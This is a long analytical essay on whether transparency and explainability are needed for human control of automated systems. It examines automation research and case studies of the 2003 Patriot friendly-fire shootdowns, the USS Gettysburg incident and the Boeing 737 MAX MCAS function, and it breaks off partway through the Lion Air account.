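# Transparency and explainability as conditions for human control of automated systems in transport, aviation and defence

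## What operators need to know in order to stay in control

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person, called the operator, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots do this when the autopilot is on, as do drivers of partly automated cars, navigators on highly automated ships and the crews of some air-defence missiles. The operator is there mainly to step in when the machine gets something wrong, and engineers, regulators and ethicists widely hold that people can do that job only if they can see what the machine is doing and why. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft engineering standard on transparency, cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle.

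Accidents have done much to persuade people that operators must understand an automated system to control it. Patriot missile batteries killed friendly aircrew in 2003. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their noses were forced down by a function that Boeing had not at first told pilots about. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a supervisor in the driver's seat. In hindsight, it is easier to name something the people in charge did not know than to show that knowing it would have saved anyone, because operators need more than knowledge.

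### Why supervision is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the difficulty. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tend to be the rare and difficult cases, and automation takes away the daily practice that would have prepared the operator for them.

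Manual skill decays, particularly the timing and size of control movements. A once-expert operator who takes over may set the plant oscillating, and then cannot easily tell whether the readings reflect a fault in the plant or her own clumsiness. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people retrieve most easily what they use often. She also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over immediately from an automatic system has no time to do this.

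Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for longer than about half an hour. Managers can require a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. A good automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

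Bainbridge argued that operators cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer was installed because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear what they would base that judgement on. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A fuller display does not solve the problem, because operators can follow the decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

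Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators' situation awareness falls, and so does the chance that they can take over when they must. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts a definition of situation awareness as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting their status into the near future. For example, a navigator perceives an echo on the radar, comprehends that it is a ferry on a crossing course, and projects that the two ships will pass too close in six minutes.

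There is some quantitative evidence for this, though less than one would like. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness. The evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of the same researchers published with a fourth author in 2014. "Degree" covers both how much of a job the machine does and how far its work extends through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed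 Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

| Outcome, as the degree of automation rises | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance when the automation breaks down and the operator resumes by hand | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators report it | −0.24 |

Six experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This suggests that the damage occurs mostly when people stop choosing the action themselves, but the analysis was post hoc and rests on only six experiments.

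The main figures also rest on limited evidence. Nine experiments measured recovery and eleven measured situation awareness. Of those eleven, five found a possible loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Most participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported finding none of the same trade-offs among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the simulation and its measures kept it from being a proper test, but Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). For cars, Vasta and Biondi describe earlier findings as mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), with only some studies showing that drivers look away from the road much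 more when partial automation is on. So the conundrum seems well supported for novices on laboratory tasks, and plausible but still disputed for experts in complex work.

The 2014 analysis examined whether clearer displays of what the automation was doing were associated with better recovery from failure. It found no such relation, but with so few experiments, the analysts were reluctant to conclude that good displays do not help.

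Operators may also accept a machine's output when they should not. This is automation bias, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines, quoting earlier work, as using an automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms while seeing an AI's suggested classification. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. People also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that was right. Operators need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants.

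### What it means to see into a system

Engineers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, label "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the seeing-through sense when the video has no lag and the controls give such good feedback that the operator forgets the robot is there and seems to handle the distant objects directly. Designers who want seeing-into transparency try to make the machine conspicuous, so that its user can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The two goals can conflict. For example, an autopilot that corrects for every disturbance without alerting the pilot gives a smooth ride but leaves the pilot with little idea of how much it is correcting.

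Control depends on transparency, which from here on means only that the people who work with a system can see its state, reasons, limits and next actions. Explainability is the capacity of a system, or of tools around it, to give a person understandable reasons for a particular output. The National Academies distinguish the terms by time, with display transparency giving a real-time understanding of the system's actions and explainability giving the logic behind an action or recommendation afterwards. Winfield and colleagues instead define explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. Two people who both ask for an "explainable" system may therefore want different things.

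Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances, whether or not she knows why. A system can be predictable without being transparent. Most people can predict what a lift will do without knowing its control logic. Transparency also doesn't guarantee predictability, since an engineer who can see all the code and every number inside a neural network may still be unable to say how it will classify an unfamiliar image.

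When the information arrives and who receives it also matter. Before a system enters service, a certifier needs its specification and evidence of how the maker tested it. A demanding assessment also requires the source code and the origin of the training data. Trainers need to know the system's modes and limits, and operators need to know its current state while it runs. Accident investigators need a record like the one a flight data recorder provides. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups (users, the public, certifiers, investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses), so a system could score 5 for investigators and 0 for users. A perfect recording doesn't help the crew during an accident, though it may save a later crew. A designer may also know about a hazard for years without the people who write the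 training course ever learning of it.

Specialists disagree about whether to focus on helping operators understand a system before, during or after its use. According to the National Academies, some argue that real-time displays matter more than ever because systems that keep learning will change beyond what operators learned in training. Others think that people in a demanding military setting are too overloaded to evaluate a machine while it acts, so they have to gain that understanding in planning and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterwards. The Academies' committee takes a middle position. It expects decisions under time pressure to depend mainly on the live display, while explanations help later by improving the operator's mental model, her working idea of how the system behaves.

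### The argument that transparency is a prerequisite

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To correct a system, a person must notice that it is going wrong.
2. She must understand the error well enough to choose a remedy.
3. She must have the authority and the means to apply it.
4. She must manage all this before the harm occurs.
5. She can notice and understand the error only if she can see the system's state, reasons and limits.
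6. So without transparency she cannot control the system.

Steps 1 to 4 are fairly uncontroversial. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list from moral philosophy. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she has causal power (she can do something that would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation, though not everything), self-control and fitting intentions. She lacks causal power if the stop button is disconnected, and she lacks self-control if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, however well the displays work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on this list and argues that interface designers should also support motivation by making the work satisfying.

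Transparency helps operators notice and understand a problem, and it can save time, which helps with step 4. It does not help with step 3, because an operator may see exactly what is wrong but have no control that fixes it, or not dare to use the control she has. The EDPS observes that people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. There is some evidence that people associate power with knowledge. In an experiment on overseeing drones, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a step beyond transparency because it adds the authority and ability to intervene.

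So transparency is not sufficient for control, and it can even work against step 1. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on a system although they contained no meaningful new information. This is partly because people also trust what makes them feel safe and what resembles a competent colleague. They may therefore trust a system that talks like a pilot as they would trust a pilot, regardless of how sound its reasoning is.

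The claim that transparency is necessary depends on step 5, which is too strong as stated. An operator can often notice an error by watching the surroundings. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and feels no braking knows enough to press the pedal before she learns why the car failed. An operator also needs less understanding if there is a safe way to stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down simply and cheaply, and contrasted them with an aircraft in flight, which a person or a machine has to stabilise.

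A system's past behaviour is a guide only to similar conditions, and operators are there largely to handle other conditions. A system that learns in service may also stop behaving as it did before. These are the main problems with the view that operators need only predictability. On that view, if thorough testing and training have taught operators what a system does in each kind of situation, and the organisation keeps it to those situations, they know when to step in and gain little from knowing its inner reasons. People use most machines this way. The disagreement partly depends on definitions. The National Academies adopt a definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", which includes predictability, so under it the two positions hardly conflict. The debate on autonomous weapons has tended to treat the properties as separate. *Principles and Framework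 for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Calvert, 2025) quotes a basic requirement that such technology be "predictable, reliable and transparent". Separating them seems better, because one can then ask which property helped the operator stay in control in a given case.

Transparency looks necessary only when the operator cannot independently check the system's output against the world and has no simple way to stop the system. The case for it grows as the system's past behaviour becomes a poorer guide to what it will do next. The general claim also appears in cautious terms in recent literature. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) states without qualification that intervening requires both understanding and control, but says only that transparency, explainability and information about uncertainty "may be" prerequisites for effective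 oversight.

Experiments can test whether transparency helps, which is a weaker claim than that control is impossible without it. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 controlled studies, more than half of them military, and found an overall trend in favour of transparency. When people supervised a system or responded to its proposals, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

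### The time budget

Step 4 lends itself to simple arithmetic. An operator can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available.

In an example with invented but plausible figures, a partly automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that its sensors have missed. If the lorry comes into view at 120 metres, the driver has 6 seconds to avoid it. She needs 2 seconds to notice it, 2 to understand that the car will not react, 1 to decide what to do and 2 to steer clear. That takes 7 seconds, so she hits it. A display that clearly shows an empty lane where the lorry stands might cut the time she needs to understand to half a second. The total would then be 5.5 seconds, and she would avoid the lorry. If the lorry comes into view at 60 metres, she has only 3 seconds. Noticing, deciding and steering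 take 5, so she would hit it even if she understood the situation instantly.

The same sum is a reason to be cautious about explanations during use, because they take time to read. A message that saves one second of puzzling but takes two seconds to read delays the operator by a second. The time needed also depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. Saghafian and colleagues cite an estimate that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 540 metres in that time.

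When operators would have too little time to step in, designers can change other parts of the arrangement. Bainbridge suggested that operators gain time by practising emergency responses until they are automatic. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automated response, whatever the investment. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) raises the option of restricting a system's speed or scope to match its supervisors, which would sacrifice some of the system's value. The National Academies also describe "on-the-loop" arrangements, in which people are not expected to prevent individual mistakes but can switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. These people keep long-run control over how the system behaves, and they need aggregate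 records more than a live display.

A demand for transparency comes down to four questions, whether it concerns an accident, an experiment or a regulation: what people could see and what was hidden, from whom it was hidden, when it was hidden, and whether showing more changed the outcome or would have changed it. The last question is usually the hardest. Experimenters can answer it by running the same task with and without the information, but accident investigators have to work out what a crew would have done with information it never had.

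## Patriot missile batteries and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a missile hit a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook it for an enemy system and fired on the battery, but no one was killed. In both shootdowns, the system identified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers supervising it accepted the identification. The RAF's board of inquiry gave a partial estimate of what would have happened if the soldiers had known more.

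### How a battery decides to fire

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, several launch stations and an engagement control station. The control station is a van in which two soldiers run the air battle. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

When the radar picks up an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. A symbol on the operators' screen shows the resulting classification, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. One criterion is whether the object answers an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, a coded query from the battery that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The codes used in Iraq included Mode 1, which was unencrypted,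 and Mode 4, which was encrypted. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder fails to answer, just as a missile does.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The crew can therefore veto an engagement in either mode, but in automatic mode it has few other ways to influence the engagement.

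Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a computer is much more likely to misidentify what it tracks. Early guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

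The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought this way of working a poor match for Iraq. The automation suited heavy missile attacks, and Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, none of which caused damage. In the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If batteries wrongly fired on only one sortie in 20,500, they would still shoot down two aircraft. Alongside nine engagements of real missiles, that would make 2 of 11 engagements mistaken, or 18 per cent, which was the actual record of the US batteries. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a particular missile warning even if the system rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile.

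### The Tornado

The Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board's findings. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery's IFF query received no reply. The track met every criterion and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so the crew fired.

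The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a jet descending towards that airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew could see the classification and the track's direction, but nothing in the Ministry's account suggests that the display showed how broad the criteria were, or that an ordinary descent could meet them.

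The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought this limited contact might also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply.

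The board was more certain about some of these factors than others:

| What would have been different | The board's view of its effect |
|---|---|
| The Tornado answers in Mode 4 | Would have prevented the classification and the engagement |
| The crew delays firing | The track would probably have changed classification as the flight path changed |
| The crew has the wider air picture | Would have been more likely to identify the track as friendly |
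| The battery has Mode 1 codes | Their absence made the accident more probable |
| The criteria match the Iraqi threat | The generic criteria contributed to the accident |
| Planners allow for Patriot positions | The aircraft might have taken a different route |

The board was most certain about the IFF fault, which the Tornado's crew did not know about. Some IFF power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but a crew could use them only if it knew the transponder had failed. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during the mission, so a warning light might have given the airmen far longer to react than the Patriot crew had. The warning might not have been enough, because the board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

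The Ministry says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained crew had less than a minute and was monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, perhaps the whole engagement in the first two cases and the final decision in the third.

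The difference affects how much the crew can check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew needs 5 seconds to notice the symbol, 10 to query the IFF and read the result, and 5 to decide and act. If they have a minute, 40 seconds remain to ask battalion headquarters about the track over the relay, which might be just enough. Ten seconds would leave no time to ask, and no explanation on the screen would have been short enough to help.

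The simplest check was to wait and see what the track did next, which required no extra equipment. But how long a crew could safely wait depended on the classification they were checking. If the track really was an anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited might die. Soldiers who believed the symbol therefore had a reason not to wait for the change of course that would probably have exposed the mistake.

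### The F/A-18

Accounts of the second shootdown differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relates the version published by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's coordination centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the batteries to launch two missiles.

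In Hawley's account, units began keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any engagement. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley considers the order to have been, in effect, an order to engage, which may be why Central Command described it as one.

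Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how this can happen when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, because their pulses can create "ghost tracks" that look like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars had produced the error together.

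An explanation of the classification would probably not have saved White, because it would have listed the ways the track resembled a ballistic missile, and a ghost track may resemble one very closely. A warning about what the system would do next, such as "batteries in automatic: will fire when ready", might have stopped the tactical director from giving the order to ready the launchers. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the order would trigger an automatic engagement or forgot it under pressure. This is the best argument for transparency in the two shootdowns, although requiring explicit consent before each shot would also have worked, without anyone having to read a message.

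### Trained to trust the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how the branch had got into this position. He worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry papers, interviewed people who knew the system and watched Patriot crews train.

Hawley concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army trained them to do. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and training and operating procedures did not reflect what the testers had learned. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The Patriot community taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's own board of inquiry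 criticised the training for its "rote drills". Hawley called the result automation bias and blamed it mainly on earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders.

The designers and testers could therefore have known about the weakness for years, but the operators, who had to act on it within a minute, did not. Some soldiers evidently did know, however, that the system made mistakes. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), about a *60 Minutes* television investigation, Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, recalls that its crew saw spurious missiles on their screens, some of which were actually American aircraft. Ding adds that many pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. It would have been more useful for the soldiers to know when the system made mistakes and how to recognise one.

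Hawley had a stake in this diagnosis because he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about the dangers of using Patriot in automatic mode. His study was also retrospective, and bad training is easy to find after an accident. Still, the RAF board separately found that Patriot crews learned to trust the system and had too little practice at spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which finished its work some months before Hawley's team reported, also noted that operators had learned to trust the software. Ding's study largely agrees, but it adds less support than it seems to because it draws on Hawley's work.

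Ding disagrees with Hawley about the remedy. He doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to override the computer. He would have preferred to involve operators in the design from the start. Ding is right that experience cannot supply a missing IFF code or radio link. But the RAF board found that a delay would probably have led to a new classification. The crew could have held fire a little longer without new information if they had had a reason to doubt the symbol, and training could have given them one. Hawley's explanation therefore seems convincing for the Tornado. For the F/A-18, training on automatic mode might have prevented the order, but operators trained only to be generally sceptical would have had to doubt two matching reports.

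### What a clearer display could have done

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not know that the system's classification criteria were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. Nor did they know that a friendly aircraft was returning along a published route. The Defense Science Board emphasised the lack of information about the airspace. It found that the Mode 4 system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share data in the way commanders tended to assume. It wrote that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone." More transparent classification software would not have given the crew any of the missing airspace data.

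Showing the Patriot crew the grounds for the Tornado's classification (a descending path towards the battery and no IFF reply) would have added little, because the crew already knew about the direction and the lack of a reply. The list might even have reassured the crew that the classification was right, since every item on it was true. A warning that returning aircraft also fitted this pattern would have been more useful, but somebody would first have had to pass the test findings to the display's designers. The crew would then have needed enough time to wait and the confidence to do so against its training. A better display alone would therefore probably have made only a modest difference.

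Narrower criteria could have prevented the false classification whether or not the crew understood the system. The rules of engagement also mattered, because they allowed the crew to fire based on that classification. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. Stricter rules might have required the crew to hold fire, even with the same information on their screen.

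Displays can matter more in other cases. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending as if to attack. Ding recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, operators had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the change themselves during combat. The correct information was available but hard to use, so a simple display change might well have helped. However, later accounts also suggest that the crew may have been looking at data for the wrong aircraft.

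### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to the rules. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that this effectively took the system out of action, since there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

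The RAF's reviewing commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a Tornado cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with changes to software, displays and training. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, that requires the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the improvised use of standby and removed the hazard that had caught out the tactical director.

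The Army also tested a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, because it reasoned that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. The test included software written to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions leading to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The crews had not met their training objectives beforehand, so the test is weak evidence about the new equipment by itself. It shows that new software and a better command post were not enough when the crews had not mastered them.

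Training improved less than equipment. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But the courses did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He had come to doubt that anyone could reliably supervise such a system, and he warned that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew formally has a veto.

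### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier over the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after the crew had begun to eject, and the other missed. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had taken over in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which its crew fights air battles, and did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly.

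As in the Tornado case, people on the Gettysburg relied on IFF without knowing that it had failed. The fault was known before the new watch began, so a proper handover might have helped more than a better display. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process and avoid this kind of gap in knowledge.

Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for failing to notice warning signs or voice concerns, as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. They mainly blamed the commanding officer. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes their finding that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's statement, quoted by Janes, cited too little integrated training with the carrier strike group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates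 did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Army's fire coordination centre was meant to give Patriot crews the wider view of the airspace and the extra people they had lacked in 2003. It resembled the combat information centre on cruisers like the Gettysburg. The Gettysburg had a full watch team as well as that centre, and the team already had access to some of the information that would have identified the jets.

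## The Boeing 737 MAX and the function pilots were not told about

Patriot crews knew that a computer was classifying what their radar picked up, though not how it could go wrong, but pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX airliners did not know that their aircraft had a function that could force the nose down. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered the function, called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Between the two crashes, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines what such a failure looked like and how to respond. This makes the accidents an unusually direct, if very small, test of whether telling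 operators about a system lets them control it.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX is a version of the older 737 Next Generation with larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the direction of its nose and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too great, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's tilt, or "trim", determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall.

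The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original version in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In outline, it worked as follows:

1. The pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. The reading from an angle-of-attack sensor passes a threshold, which depends on the aircraft's speed.
3. MCAS tilts the stabiliser to lower the nose, for up to about ten seconds.
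4. Once the reading falls below the threshold, MCAS moves the stabiliser back.
5. The pilot can stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on her control wheel. If the reading is still high five seconds after she releases them, MCAS lowers the nose again.

The MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS never reached step 4 and kept lowering the nose as long as the flaps were up and the electric trim was on. If the pilot undid only part of each movement, the aircraft became harder and harder to hold level.

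Boeing first intended MCAS for fairly high speeds, at which a small movement of the stabiliser has a large effect, and limited each activation to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, Boeing's pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its classification at "major", which covers rare failures that add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. Requirements are stricter for failures classified as "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

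### What Boeing disclosed

When the MAX entered service in 2017, the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Boeing reasoned that pilots would rarely encounter the function in normal flight and that, if it malfunctioned, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for. The company also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the new model.

The FAA officials who set training requirements agreed to the omission in 2016, when they believed that MCAS worked only at high speed. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials about the system's extension to low speeds. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the Democratic majority's staff on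 the House Transportation Committee blamed "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management", engineers' faulty assumptions and poor FAA oversight. The committee's Republicans called the findings partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but Boeing's admission supports the finding about transparency.

Boeing also failed to disclose a fault in an alert. The "angle of attack disagree" message was supposed to appear on every MAX when the two sensors gave different readings. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, about a fifth of the fleet. Neither of the aircraft that crashed had a working alert. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. It told airlines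 and the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing maintains that no action or procedure in flight requires pilots to know the angle of attack. That may be true of the written procedures, but a pilot facing several alerts at once also needs to know which fault is causing them.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, traces the fault to a newly installed left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, a device that loudly vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from liftoff until the end of the flight. His airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. When the flaps were up, MCAS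 began lowering the nose.

The crew countered several MCAS activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and may have helped, but no one on board had been told about MCAS.

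After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The KNKT found that the defect entry was incomplete and that the fault went unrepaired. As on the USS Gettysburg, a new crew then took over without knowing what was wrong. A working "angle of attack disagree" alert might have been most useful after this landing, because the captain could have reported a symptom that pointed directly to the sensor.

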